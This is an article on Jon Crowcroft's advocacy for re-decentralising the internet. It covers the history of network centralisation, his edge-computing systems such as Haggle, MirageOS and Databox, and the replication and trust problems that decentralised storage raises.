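# Jon Crowcroft's Case for Re-decentralising the Internet, and What It Implies for Power over AI

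## How a decentralised internet came to depend on a few companies

Re-decentralisation is the proposal to return ownership and management of online data and services to many users, communities and organisations. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, has advocated it for about two decades. He starts from the observation that engineers built the internet so that nobody had to run it as a whole, but people now use it mostly through services that a handful of firms run. Since 2023 he has applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI) and the companies that control it.

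Crowcroft has held the Marconi chair of communications systems since October 2001, according to the University of Cambridge. He is also researcher-at-large at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, where he was programme chair from 2016 to 2018. The Royal Society, in *Professor Jon Crowcroft FREng FRS*, credits him with founding opportunistic networking, in which devices store messages and pass them on when their carriers happen to meet. His University of Cambridge profile lists the Centre for Redecentralisation as part of his research.

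Two of Crowcroft's advisory posts give him an interest in the outcome, because they are with organisations that he has helped to direct and that he cites as evidence that alternatives can work. Matrix is an open protocol for secure messaging between independently run servers. Crowcroft is one of its "Guardians", who are the legal directors of the non-profit foundation behind it, according to *About Matrix*. He once supervised Matrix's co-founder, Matthew Hodgson, on an earlier chat system and complained that it wasn't decentralised enough. Dataswyft is a venture-funded company that supplies personal data stores, where people keep their data under their own control and decide which programs may use it. Companies House's *Company Overview for DATASWYFT LTD* records Crowcroft as a director from October 2015 to September 2019, and *Jon Crowcroft's Home Page* still listed the company among his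 advisory boards in March 2026.

### Distributed, federated and decentralised

Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, drew the best-known diagram of these terms in 1964. In his centralised network, every line runs to one hub. In his decentralised network, several hubs connect to each other, and his distributed network is a mesh without hubs. According to *Decentralisation in the blockchain space*, every node in the mesh has roughly as many connections as any other, there is more than one route between nodes, and the network stays connected after a few nodes fail, even if an attacker chooses which ones. These terms describe the shape of the network and don't specify who owns the nodes.

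Crowcroft wrote *Redhouse Gases* (2020), a manifesto for re-decentralisation, with Gareth Tyson of Queen Mary University of London and Richard Mortier of Cambridge. It defines centralisation as the concentration of "ownership and management", and gives the old telephone network as an example. Until about 1980 most telephone systems were national monopolies. Some spread their technical management and daily operation widely, so an engineer could fairly call them distributed, but they were still centralised by this definition because one organisation owned and administered the whole system.

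Mark Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023) separates the two questions in much the same way. It was published in the series that carries the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols, but it gives Nottingham's own view and not the IETF's. Nottingham calls a function centralised when one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" it. A single point of failure is a different and easier problem, which engineers solve by adding backup equipment. A big cloud company has plenty of backup equipment in many places but, like the telephone monopoly, it still tends to run all of it on a single body of code under uniform administration.

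"Distributed" describes where the machines and the work are, while "decentralised" describes who is in charge. A service is decentralised when many independent parties own and manage it. Federation is one way to arrange this. Independently run servers communicate through a shared protocol, as in email, so a user of one server can reach users of all the others. *SoK* (2018), a paper on ledgers and voting systems, observes that in general usage "decentralised" has come to cover both federated and distributed networks.

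A federated protocol doesn't guarantee a decentralised service, because users may all pick the same server. Matrix has this problem. The foundation's *2025 Annual Report* counts 1.15 million monthly active users on the open federation and 234,000 daily active users on the foundation's own server. Anyone active on a given day is also active in that month, so one server accounts for at least a fifth of the network's monthly users. The foundation now advertises other hosts to reduce that share.

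### From packets to platforms

Crowcroft (2024), in the slides *Campaign for Re-Decentralization*, sums up the starting point in one bullet, which says that the Internet Protocol was decentralised, internet service providers are federated, and the web had no "top". The 2020 manifesto tells the story at length, one layer of technology at a time. It describes itself as a set of "very personal views" and "potentially revisionist history", and invites people who were there to disagree. Its account calls for some caution, because it places Donald Davies, who came up with packet switching in Britain, at the Post Office, but he worked at the National Physical Laboratory.

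The bottom layer is the packet. A computer cuts a message into pieces of a few thousand bits and puts an address on each. Routers pass each piece along and keep no record of the conversation it belongs to. If a router fails, the two ends can continue over another path. Routers find these paths by periodically exchanging information. Sending, forwarding and route-finding are separate jobs, and Crowcroft and colleagues stress that none has a central coordinator. They admit that the original motive for this design is uncertain. The usual explanation is that Baran wanted a network that would survive an attack, but some people dispute this.

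The internet is a collection of separately owned networks. Each owner can choose how to route traffic within its network, but to reach the rest of the internet, networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. Two networks may exchange traffic as peers, or one may pay the other to carry it. Over time, exchange points, where many networks connect in one place, have taken over much of the role of the large long-distance carriers, and traffic now crosses fewer intermediaries. The three authors can't say whether this has made the internet more or less centralised.

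Names and certificates, by contrast, had a centre from the start. The Domain Name System translates names, such as a university's web address, into numerical addresses. Many organisations run parts of it, but it has a single list at the top. Nottingham considers this unavoidable because a name has to mean the same thing everywhere, and notes that the list is overseen by ICANN, a body with representatives of governments, operators and users. Browsers use certificates to check that a site is genuine. Every browser trusts the certificate authorities that issue them, so a break-in at one authority, such as the one at the Dutch firm DigiNotar, puts users of many unrelated sites at risk. Ownership of the authorities is also geographically concentrated. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) examined about 232,000 domains in the European Union and the BRICS countries and found that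 authorities in the United States had issued 75.9% of the certificates for the EU domains and 77.8% for the BRICS domains.

The way the name system handles lookups has changed. Browsers used to send their name queries to local servers around the world. Jari Arkko, in *Consolidation, Centralisation, and the Internet Architecture*, describes how they began to encrypt these queries, which protects users from eavesdroppers, and to send them to a few global services such as Cloudflare's and Google's. Arkko, a former chair of the IETF, considers these services well run but also tempting targets for surveillance and attack. Later measurements, summarised in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), show that a small number of cloud providers handle a disproportionate share of name queries.

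Email is older than the internet. In the 1970s Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, connected computers running its Unix operating system over ordinary phone lines. The machines copied files to each other, including mail and the articles of Usenet, a worldwide set of threaded discussions that people contributed to for three decades. Nobody owned Usenet, and groups that wanted order appointed moderators. Crowcroft and colleagues think most people have forgotten this lesson in controlling content by consent. Internet mail was decentralised too, and anyone may still run a mail server, but few do. In independent accounts, Arkko and Nottingham both blame spam. The defences against it have made servers laborious to run, and they tend to recognise only the largest senders. If a large provider decides that mail from a small one is unwanted, the small one has little recourse.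 Users have therefore drifted to a few companies, although the email protocol remains federated.

The web owed its early growth to a similar looseness. Tim Berners-Lee made links one-way, so a page can link to another without its owner's permission, and the owner need not keep track of incoming links. Two-way links would have needed a central register to keep both ends up to date. The drawback is that links break when pages move, which Crowcroft considers well worth accepting. In undated slides called *The Once&Future Internet*, he notes that the arrangement "scales", with repairs left for later. Nottingham agrees that people saw the early web as a decentralising force, and that its potential to centralise became clear only once large sites had come to dominate social networking and online marketplaces.

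Peer-to-peer file sharing was an attempt to keep content delivery in users' hands. With BitTorrent, a downloader fetches different blocks of a file from different people and uploads blocks in return, under a tit-for-tat rule that discourages downloading without uploading. Some studies found that this used network capacity optimally. Internet providers still often opposed it, and under pressure BitTorrent's designers made its traffic yield to other traffic. Some peer-to-peer systems became partly centralised even without such pressure. Skype, for example, came to rely on "supernodes", a minority of machines that did a larger share of the work.

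In the late 1980s engineers added multicast to the internet, which lets one sender reach many receivers while the network makes the copies. Anyone could send to any group, and people came to see that as dangerous. More restrictive versions followed, but few networks use even those. Instead, video and other bulk content came to depend on content delivery networks, companies that keep copies of popular material on their own machines close to the audience. Cloud computing, which rents out space in warehouses of machines, and the social platforms developed in the same years. Ride-hailing and room-rental firms then extended the pattern to physical goods, with one company owning the service through which customers find cars or spare rooms that belong to thousands of people.

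Recent figures support this last point. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) matched 1.38 million website address records from January 2026 to the companies that own the addresses. Cloudflare had 40.0% of the records and Amazon 16.9%, and the top three companies together had 59.2%. A site with several addresses counts several times in these figures. Cloudflare also often relays traffic for machines that someone else owns, though it can still stop the traffic it relays.

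The manifesto's claim of a "massive swing" towards centralisation after 2000 in almost all the internet's layers is stronger than its evidence supports. Packets still move without a coordinator, it is unclear whether routing between networks has centralised, and names and certificates have always had a central root. The swing is clearest in the services that run on top of these layers, namely mail, hosting, content delivery and social networks.

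### Why the services drifted

Crowcroft and colleagues sort the pressures towards centralisation into technical (such as the need to handle more users), managerial (such as the wish for control) and economic (such as mergers). In his 2024 slides, Crowcroft adds economies of scale, because a data centre does the same work more cheaply than scattered machines. He also writes that once the data is in one place, there is "infinite temptation" to use all of it for advertising and for models of everyone's behaviour.

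Network effects are probably the strongest of the economic forces. A communication service is worth more to each user the more people it reaches. Arkko notes that on the open web or in email, a newcomer adds value for everybody, whichever provider the newcomer picks. On a closed social network, only that network's users benefit, so the largest service is the most valuable one to join and users have less and less practical choice. Operators can also choose to stop being open. Nottingham's example is XMPP, a federated chat protocol that several large operators adopted and then ran as closed systems, so that their users could not reach anyone elsewhere. Nottingham adds a cause that the manifesto leaves out. Large sites secured legal prohibitions against interoperability, which made it harder to leave.

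The manifesto's most distinctive item is "involuntary centralisation". A group that builds its own platform and runs it on its own machines still needs a certificate from an authority that browsers trust, and its traffic will probably cross one of the big carriers. Its members will also want to write to friends who use the dominant webmail service, and to do so they have to accept that service's terms. The small mail servers in Nottingham's account are in this position, which makes involuntary centralisation one of the better supported claims in the history.

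People disagree about how much harm this concentration does. In a 2024 slide, Crowcroft warns that the digital world has "a gene pool size of 1", so a single undiscovered flaw could bring all of it down. Nottingham accepts that uniform software magnifies small faults. But several cloud companies sell similar services, and a customer who can switch between them, or use two at once, is less exposed than a subscriber to the old telephone monopoly. Nottingham also thinks that some concentration benefits users, through lower costs and more expert security, and that protocol design alone can't prevent the rest. If that is right, re-decentralisation will need more than better protocols, because most of the causes of concentration lie in markets and law.

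Data makes it harder for competitors to catch up with the largest firms. Arkko describes a loop in which more users supply more data for training machine-learning models, the models improve the service, and the better service attracts more users. Discussions of how to weaken this loop often mention federated learning and open-weight models. Federated learning (FL) trains a shared model without gathering the raw data. Each device adjusts a copy of the model using its own data and sends only the adjustment to a coordinator, which combines the results and sends out a new version. Federated learning is easily confused with federated servers, but a single company can run the coordinator and own the finished model. Crowcroft writes on a slide in *Re-decentralization* (2026) that "FL is not decentralised". An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware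 can download and run. Users control their own copies, but the developer still decides what to train and when to release it.

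## Systems built for the edge, 2004 to 2019

Well before the manifesto, Crowcroft helped build systems for the edge of the network, the devices at or near the user, such as phones, home computers and local servers. Haggle let phones pass messages to each other when their owners met. MirageOS made network services small enough to run on a small computer at home. Databox kept personal data in the home and ran programs on it there. Crowcroft was usually one of many authors, and others led most of the engineering.

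### Messages carried in pockets

Two people sitting side by side often can't email each other without an internet connection, because their mail programs need a name server and a mail server somewhere else. *HAGGLE* (Upton, Liberatore and colleagues, 2004) proposed a way around this. Crowcroft and five others wrote this design document, which came out of Intel's research laboratory in Cambridge. In one of its scenarios, a traveller with unsent messages walks past a stranger who is online at an airport hotspot, and the stranger's laptop sends the messages. In another, drivers at the front of a traffic jam pass word of its cause back from car to car.

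A Haggle message lists the sender, the contents, an expiry time and as many identifiers for the recipient as the sender can supply, such as a name, an email address or even a photograph. A device that receives a message can show it to its user, pass it on and delete it, keep it to pass on later, ignore it, or provide the service it requests. The device chooses using local information, including who is nearby and whom it has encountered recently. The design does not guarantee delivery, and it assumes that devices will cooperate and that storage and, to a lesser extent, battery power will soon stop being scarce.

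*Haggle* (2007), by Su, Scott and colleagues, again including Crowcroft, describes a working prototype. A user's ordinary mail program hands the message to Haggle software on the same machine, which looks up all the known ways to reach the recipient. Each forwarding method then proposes tasks and gives each one a benefit score. The "direct" method gives a full score if the recipient is in range. The "epidemic" method proposes copying the message to every device in range and gives a lower score, because the copies may not arrive. In the prototype, a resource manager weighs these scores against the network time each task would take and carries out the tasks that are worth it.

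The test used two laptops. With no internet connection, one sent the other emails with attachments of up to 10 megabytes. The emails arrived faster than through Google's mail service, which at the time did not allow the largest attachments. The second laptop could also open web pages that the first had stored before the researchers switched off the access point. Haggle did less well when both the direct and internet routes were available, because the wireless cards were slow to switch between them. The test showed that unmodified mail and web programs can work between neighbouring machines, but not how often people with such machines would meet.

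To find out, Hui, Chaintreau and colleagues (2005), in *Pocket Switched Networks and Human Mobility in Conference Environments*, gave 54 small Bluetooth recorders called iMotes to people attending the Infocom networking conference in Miami. About every two minutes, each iMote searched for five seconds and recorded which Bluetooth devices were in range. Eleven failed and two were never returned, which left 41 with usable data. These logged 22,459 contacts with each other and 5,791 with phones and other devices nearby. The gaps between contacts followed much the same pattern for both, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the volunteers alone.

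*Impact of Human Mobility on the Design of Opportunistic Forwarding Algorithms* (Chaintreau, Hui and colleagues, 2006) combined the Infocom data with two smaller iMote experiments and three data sets from other universities. Crowcroft co-authored both studies. The last two groups in the table are less direct evidence than the others, because the researchers counted two devices as in contact whenever both used or could detect the same Wi-Fi access point.

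| Who carried the devices | Devices | Days | Contacts per pair per day | Gaps longer than a day | Approximate exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel researchers and interns, Cambridge | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–3% | 0.9 |
| Research group at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory | 12 | 5 | 6.4 | 2–3% | 0.9 |
| Infocom attendees | 41 | 3 | 4.6 | 2–3% | 0.4 |
| Students in Toronto | 23 | 16 | 0.35 | 13% | 0.9 |
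| Users of handheld computers, UC San Diego | 273 | 77 | 0.034 | 15% | 0.3 |
| Laptop and handheld users, Dartmouth | 6,648 | 114 | 0.0008 | 20% | 0.3 |

The exponent α in the last column describes how quickly long gaps become rare. If X is the gap between one meeting of a pair and the next, counted in time steps, Chaintreau and colleagues modelled it as

P[X ≥ t] = t^(−α).

With α = 0.4, doubling t reduces the share of gaps that last at least t by only about a quarter. Most earlier models of how people move lacked this heavy tail and implied exponential decay, in which very long gaps practically never happen.

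The average gap equals the sum of these probabilities over every t, and the sum is infinite when α is 1 or less. A message has worse prospects still, because it reaches its carrier at an arbitrary moment, which is more likely to fall within a long gap than a short one. The consequences for delay, assuming that each contact lasts long enough to transfer everything, are as follows:

- If α is above 2, handing the message to a single carrier gives a finite average delay.
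- If α is between 1 and 2, the sender needs more than 1/(α − 1) carriers, each with a copy, and the network needs at least twice as many devices as copies. For α = 1.5 that means three copies.
- If α is 1 or less, no forwarding scheme gives a finite average delay, even if every device copies the message to every other device it meets.

All six data sets fell in the last category. Most messages could still arrive quickly, because a few extremely long waits can make the average infinite. The proof assumes that pairs meet independently of each other and that the power law continues forever. Chaintreau and colleagues had doubts about the second assumption, since an experiment of a few days can't record a gap of several weeks.

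They were right to doubt the result. *Power Law and Exponential Decay of Inter Contact Times between Mobile Devices* (Karagiannis, Le Boudec and Vojnović, 2007) examined six data sets, including some of the same ones and a GPS record of 196 vehicles. The distribution of gaps between meetings followed a power law up to about half a day, then fell off exponentially. Karagiannis and his colleagues suggest that this may be because people return to favourite places. With an exponential tail the average delay is finite, so the earlier result was too pessimistic. The average gap between meetings of the same pair was still 3.3 hours at Infocom and 87 hours among people carrying Bluetooth phones at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Extra carriers can shorten the wait, but such a network suits only messages that can arrive hours late, not phone calls.

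Copying a message to everyone uses up storage and battery, so the next problem was choosing which devices should carry it. *BUBBLE Rap* (Hui, Crowcroft and Yoneki, 2008) bases the choice on social relationships, which change more slowly than people's movements. Each device belongs to at least one community and has two popularity rankings, one for the whole network and one within its community. A carrier outside the recipient's community gives the message to any device it meets that is more popular overall or belongs to that community. Once the message is inside the community, the original carrier can delete its copy, and the message moves only to members with a higher local ranking until it reaches the recipient or expires.

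Popularity means how often a device lies on the fastest route between two others. A phone can't observe this, but it can count how many different devices it meets in six hours. In the MIT data, this count correlated with popularity at 0.95. The total number of devices a phone ever met predicted popularity less well.

Hui and colleagues tested BUBBLE Rap by replaying recorded contacts in a simulator, with 1,000 messages per run and 20 runs for each setting. They compared it with a simpler scheme that allowed four copies and four hops. Among two year-groups of Cambridge undergraduates, BUBBLE Rap delivered almost as many messages as the simpler scheme with 45% of the transmissions. In three weeks of data from eight groups at MIT, it again delivered almost as many, with half the simpler scheme's transmissions and a fifth of those used by copying to everyone.

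These results partly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers calculated the communities and popularity rankings centrally from recorded data. They tested parts of a version in which phones estimate these themselves, and estimating popularity from past encounters lowered delivery by up to 10%. But the test was probably too hard in another respect, because every pair of people was equally likely to exchange messages. By contrast, 70 people surveyed at the Computer Laboratory exchanged about half of their email with people they met daily.

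In the simulation, a few popular people's devices also did a large part of the relaying. These were ordinary phones, so ownership stayed dispersed even though the work was concentrated, as it was on Skype's supernodes. In real life, those people would have to accept the drain on their batteries, but the simulation did not include anyone who refused to relay.

### Services without a general-purpose operating system

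Haggle moved messages between personal devices. Home mail and web servers pose a different problem, because their software is bulky and needs constant security updates. MirageOS reduces both the size of the software and the need for updates, although its designers first intended it for the cloud.

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share the same hardware. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. A typical virtual machine does a single job, such as answering domain name queries, but runs a complete copy of Linux or Windows to do it. *Unikernels* (2013), by Madhavapeddy, Mortier and colleagues, proposed leaving out everything the job doesn't need. Crowcroft was the last of the nine authors listed.

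In MirageOS the parts of an operating system, including the network code, storage and device drivers, are libraries written in the programming language OCaml. A developer writes the application in the same language, names the libraries it uses and includes the configuration in the program. The compiler follows these references and links only the modules the application needs. The result is a unikernel, a single file that starts directly as a virtual machine. The hypervisor handles the physical hardware, so MirageOS's developers do not have to write drivers for every kind of network card or disk, which had proved too much work for earlier systems of this type.

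A unikernel is smaller and starts faster because it leaves out most of the hundreds of thousands of lines of code that even a simple conventional virtual machine runs each time it starts. Madhavapeddy and colleagues built a name server that took up 200 kilobytes, compared with over 400 megabytes for a virtual machine running BIND, a widely used name server. Their server also outperformed BIND by 45%.

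A smaller system has less code for an attacker to exploit. A unikernel contains only the services its developer specified, so it won't run a forgotten background service that someone can break into, as a conventional machine may. OCaml rules out many of the memory errors that attackers exploit. A unikernel can also have the hypervisor "seal" it after it starts, which fixes its memory layout so that no region is both writable and executable. An attacker who gets data into the machine then can't run that data as a program.

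But changing a setting in a unikernel may mean recompiling the whole service, and the developers had to rewrite basic network protocols in OCaml. Madhavapeddy and colleagues also treat the hypervisor as trustworthy and assume that a cloud customer trusts the provider. This matters for re-decentralisation because a unikernel in a rented data centre protects its owner from other tenants and outsiders but leaves the provider with as much control as before.

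Moving the service to a machine that its user owns removes this dependence. *Jitsu* (Madhavapeddy, Leonard and colleagues, 2015), which has Crowcroft among its twelve authors, describes a system that does this on small, low-power computers with ARM processors, the type of chip found in phones. Such a computer can't keep many services running at once, so Jitsu starts each one only when someone asks for it. The first version, which Skjegstad announced to other MirageOS developers in *Just-In-Time Summoning of Unikernels* (2014), was a name server that could also start unikernels. When a visitor's computer asks for the address of a site, Jitsu checks whether the name belongs to one of its unikernels, starts that unikernel if necessary and replies with its address.

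If a visitor tries to connect before the service is ready, Jitsu accepts the connection and hands it over once the service has started, so the visitor doesn't have to send the request again. The unikernels took up about 1 megabyte each and started in a few hundred milliseconds, according to a summary of *Jitsu*. A University of Cambridge poster gives a start-up time below 10 milliseconds, shorter than the visitor's wait for the address, on the Intel-type processors common in desktop computers and servers. A household could therefore host many rarely used services on one cheap machine, but it would still need a home connection that stays up and has enough upload capacity.

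### Programs that travel to the data

*Unclouded Vision* (Crowcroft, Madhavapeddy and colleagues, 2011) treated the cloud and the fully decentralised systems that academics had long favoured as two extremes. It proposed an architecture called Droplets, which would let people trade off the advantages and disadvantages of each in a controlled way. Crowcroft was not arguing for the abolition of data centres in these years. The paper sketched three applications that would benefit from Droplets, but unlike Haggle and MirageOS, Droplets was a proposal with no measured results.

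*Personal Data* (2015), which Crowcroft co-wrote, proposed Databox, a personal data store. It could span several devices, but at least one part would be physical, such as a home hub.

The usual online service copies its users' data to its own servers and runs its programs there. Databox reverses the direction of travel:

1. The box collects data from sources that its owner has approved, such as sensors in the home or a record of programmes watched.
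2. The owner downloads an app to the box.
3. The app reads the data it has permission to use and does its calculations on the box.
4. Only the result leaves, for example a recommendation or a summary.

Horizon's *Databox*, a project page from a research institute at the University of Nottingham, explains why personal data should stay in the box. A company that receives a copy of someone's data may prove untrustworthy or suffer a leak, and copies could then end up anywhere. An app can also learn about a group by combining the results from many people's boxes.

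The protection depends on what counts as a result. A television recommendation reveals little about a viewer, while a detailed profile of that viewer's tastes may reveal nearly as much as the viewing history behind it. Databox lets its owner check and refuse requests for such results, but the owner has to understand the requests well enough to decide. Crowcroft had already helped to draw up the principles of Human-Data Interaction, which concern people's power over data about them and include this kind of understanding.

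The BBC's research department announced its work on Databox with the University of Nottingham in 2017, and in 2019 it built a prototype called BBC Box. TVBEurope's *BBC unveils personal data centralisation box* describes a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, that ran the Databox software. With the participant's explicit permission, it brought together personal data from several sources, and programs on the box could use that data to build a profile of the participant. The profile was stored in the participant's home rather than on a company's servers. The BBC wanted to learn whether this could support new services, especially for younger audiences, and whether personal data stores might become a public utility.

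### What became of the systems

Databox did not become a BBC product, but the BBC kept experimenting with personal data stores. By September 2021 BBC R&D (2021) was exploring newer ones, and it presented the BBC Box device as an earlier step. Advanced Television's *BBC social TV personal data project* reports a later trial that let people watch programmes together online while a personal data store gave them more control over what the service kept about them.

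Similarly, no everyday messaging service grew out of Haggle, although a later version ran on mobile phones in an office and other researchers have cited Hui and colleagues' paper on BUBBLE Rap more than 800 times. Upton and colleagues had criticised an older line of research on wireless networks for having "no significant end-user deployment in sight" after nearly a decade, and the same criticism came to apply to their own work.

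MirageOS found commercial users, though not mainly in people's homes. In January 2016 Docker, whose software packages programs to run on almost any machine, bought Unikernel Systems, a Cambridge start-up founded by MirageOS developers. Docker then used MirageOS networking code in its Mac and Windows products. Complete unikernels have spread more slowly, largely because existing programs are hard to adapt to them. Xen, the hypervisor on which MirageOS first ran, had already taken a similar path. According to Crowcroft and colleagues, it began as a way to share the spare capacity of home computers and became one of the foundations of the commercial cloud.

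The difference probably comes from who had to change their behaviour. A company can put MirageOS code into one product and benefit immediately, because the code uses standard internet protocols and nobody at the other end needs to know about it. Haggle is nearly useless to its first user, since it needs other people nearby who run it and will carry strangers' messages. Its designers knew this and made it work with existing mail and web services, but that gave a person with a good connection little reason to install it, and even less as mobile coverage improved.

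Databox needed the cooperation of the companies whose power it was meant to limit. They would have to write apps for the box and accept the apps' results in place of the data they now collect. A firm that earns money from its users' histories has little incentive to do so, however well the box works. The BBC could experiment with Databox because, as a public broadcaster, it doesn't depend on selling targeted advertising to its British audience.

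## The 2020 manifesto and the engineering it requires

Databox could succeed only if companies that profit from personal data agreed to do without it. *Redhouse Gases*, the 2020 manifesto, argues more generally for taking that data, and the computing that goes with it, away from those companies. Crowcroft and colleagues also set out the engineering problems this raises, and Crowcroft has since revised the list in talks and blog posts.

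### Why control should return to users

The manifesto argues first that whoever holds a large amount of data can charge rent for it instead of making anything new, so concentrated data leads to concentrated wealth. Even a holder that means no harm is always tempted to extract more from the data. This concentration isn't technically necessary, because the tools for building peer-to-peer systems already exist. The manifesto concludes that control should go back to users, and calls this a "modest push-back" rather than an attack on digital capitalism. It also predicts that decentralised systems will respond faster, use less energy and protect privacy better, but it offers no measurements. In a later blog post, *databox 2.0* (2023), Crowcroft accepted that encrypting copies on other people's machines would reduce the energy saving.

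The manifesto's main illustration is a pair of rented shoes. The company that owns them tells the wearer that the soles are wearing out, that a doctor may need to know how little the wearer walks, and that the wearer's gait suggests a gay dating site might be of interest. A shop that sells shoes can do none of this, because its relationship with the customer ends with the sale. Most online services are rented in this sense, because the provider's relationship with users continues for as long as they use the service.

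Crowcroft and colleagues argue that data isn't property, because someone who gives away a copy still has the original and copying costs almost nothing. Data can also take so little effort to create that it doesn't resemble intellectual property either. They care about people having control over how others use their data. They still want payment, since one of their closing points is that anyone who can access a person's data owes that person something. In *The emergent property market* (2020), Crowcroft went further and speculated, in the style of 1960s science fiction, that the idea of property might disappear altogether.

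The manifesto takes its account of control from Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues (2014), in *Human-Data Interaction*, which Crowcroft co-wrote. It has three principles:

- Legibility means that people can understand what data others hold about them and what those others infer from it. Publishing the details is not enough if only experts can follow them. One suggestion is a regular statement showing who has accessed a person's data and what they did with it.
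- Agency is the capacity to act on that understanding, for example by opting out or by correcting the data and the inferences.
- Negotiability lets people revisit their decisions when circumstances change, such as when their data crosses a border or their own attitudes shift.

A central company could in principle satisfy all three. Mortier and colleagues doubted that companies would, because the algorithms that draw the inferences are valuable trade secrets and the firms that gather data hold most of the power. But the manifesto concedes that a different business model might solve much of the problem. If people paid a trusted third party with no interest in advertising, they might not need to store their data at the edge. The argument about temptation is therefore a stronger case for changing who controls and profits from data than for keeping the data at home.

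Crowcroft's monoculture argument is that one undiscovered flaw could bring down the whole digital world, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. According to his 2024 slides, such a flaw, called a "zero day" if attackers find it before the software's makers do, might also expose everyone's data. Encryption would not solve this, he wrote in 2023, because a central store of encrypted data can still fail, close or change its terms. An attack on a varied set of systems would probably reach fewer people.

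Real failures have been smaller. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, cites a typing error by an Amazon engineer in 2017 that took several other large web services offline. Spreading ownership also doesn't necessarily produce varied software. LOCKSS is a network of libraries that preserve each other's journals. In *Decentralized Systems Aren't*, David Rosenthal (2024) recalls that he and his colleagues kept its protocol very simple so that others would write their own versions, but the rest of the software proved too complicated and every library ended up running the same code. In early 2024, about 85% of the machines that approve transactions on Ethereum, a blockchain with many independent operators, also ran a single program. Having several independently written programs protects against a zero day, and Crowcroft asks for this separately in his January 2026 slides.

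### Six copies at home

Home machines fail more often than data centres, and home broadband usually uploads much more slowly than it downloads. The manifesto's remedy is replication, which cloud companies already use. In the slides *Espresso Martini*, Crowcroft (2025) says the cloud usually keeps three copies and notes that measurements of mobile and Wi-Fi connections suggest six would be enough at the edge.

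Suppose, for illustration, that each cloud copy is up 99.9% of the time and each home copy 97%, and that they fail independently. The chance that all the copies are down at once is 0.001³ for three cloud copies and 0.03⁶ for six home copies.

| | Three cloud copies | Six home copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all are down | 1 in a billion | 7.3 in 10 billion |
| Majority needed | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
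| Share of time a majority is up | 99.9997% | 99.95% |
| Time without a majority, per year | 1.6 minutes | 4.4 hours |

Reading a photograph takes only one working copy, so six home copies keep it as available as three cloud copies do. Crowcroft's 2024 slides set a target of "10 9s", or 99.99999999% availability, which allows about three milliseconds of downtime a year. Six home copies or three cloud copies fall just short of that target, but seven home copies would meet it.

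Changes are harder because the copies have to agree on them. If two halves of the group could each accept a different change to the same file, nobody would know which version was right. The usual safeguard is to require a majority, and the homes then do much worse than the cloud. If exactly three of the six are down, the remaining three are not a majority and can't make a change. The chance of that is 20 × 0.03³ × 0.97³, or about 1 in 2,000.

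All these figures assume that the copies fail independently. If a power cut or faulty update takes all six homes offline together for an hour a year, the chance of finding them all down rises to about 1 in 9,000, and adding more copies with the same weakness doesn't reduce it.

*Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (Raman, Joglekar and colleagues, 2019) measured outages on Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter on which anyone can run a server. It used records from a service that checked 4,328 Mastodon servers every five minutes for 15 months. An outage at one Japanese hosting company took down 97 servers at once. On another day, 105 went down because their certificates, all from the same authority, had expired. The average server was unavailable 10.95% of the time, compared with 1.25% for Twitter in 2007, when it was notoriously unreliable. If data were copied to six such servers,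 a majority of the copies would be available only about 98% of the time, even if the servers failed independently.

Part of the problem is the majority rule itself. In Paxos, a widely used consensus algorithm, a would-be leader first asks the copies to ignore earlier leaders and report any change they have already accepted. It then sends new changes and waits for the copies to accept each one. Each step normally needs responses from a majority of the copies. Any two majorities share at least one member, so a new leader always learns of earlier decisions.

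Howard, Malkhi and Spiegelman (2016), in *Flexible Paxos*, proved that this is stricter than necessary. If Q₁ copies must answer when a leader takes over and Q₂ must accept each change, a system of N copies is safe as long as

Q₁ + Q₂ > N.

Ten copies can therefore accept changes with only three present, as long as eight are available whenever the leader has to be replaced. With six copies, three are enough to accept a change and four to choose a new leader. At least three of the six homes are up about 99.999% of the time, so too few are up to accept a change for six minutes a year instead of 4.4 hours.

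That gain lasts only while the leader stays up, and a home computer that is up 97% of the time is offline for eleven days a year. That is a good reason to want consensus without a leader, as Crowcroft does. *A Decentralized and Self-Adaptive Approach for Monitoring Volatile Edge Environments* (2024) describes such a scheme, in which a client queries several copies directly, because electing leaders creates a bottleneck and adds delay. But in *WPaxos* (2017), Ailijiang, Charapko and colleagues found that a system with several leaders, each close to the data in use, significantly outperformed leaderless ones across five Amazon cloud regions. Data centres are better connected than homes, so this result may not apply to home computers.

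In his January 2026 slides, Crowcroft asks for replication that is "Leaderless, Adaptive, Tunable". The best-connected groups of machines would settle changes by majority, and the updates would then spread gradually to the rest. For common cases he would use data that people only add to, or data structures whose copies can change separately and later merge into the same result. Neither needs a vote, so someone could add a photograph to an album even without a majority. He warned in 2023 that consensus at the edge had not been stress-tested enough to show that it was as good as the simpler methods used in data centres.

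### Whose machines, and whose keys

A household that wants six copies of its data needs five other people's machines. In his 2025 slides, Crowcroft suggests using those of friends, family and colleagues, and asks "who to trust". A cloud provider is bound by a contract and could lose its business if it broke it, whereas an acquaintance might delete or alter the data they store. A system that can survive dishonest members (a property called Byzantine fault tolerance) is much harder to build than one that only has to survive breakdowns. One person may also pose as several (a Sybil attack), in which case copies that seem to be on separate machines may be on the same one. Meeting in person helps to establish who people are, but Crowcroft notes that a network built this way grows slowly.

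The manifesto uses a digital identity service as an example. A customer who has to prove their age scans a fingerprint, and software converts it into a number from which nobody can reconstruct the print. The service looks up the number and answers only whether the customer is over 21. If one organisation ran this for everyone, as Microsoft tried to do with its Passport system, it would hold too much power and attract attackers. Instead, several services could each hold part of the data, or approved members could keep it in a shared ledger. But those members would need some form of identification to sign in to the ledger, which is itself meant to provide identification. Crowcroft and colleagues ask whether this circularity is a "showstopper" and say they know of no convincing solution.

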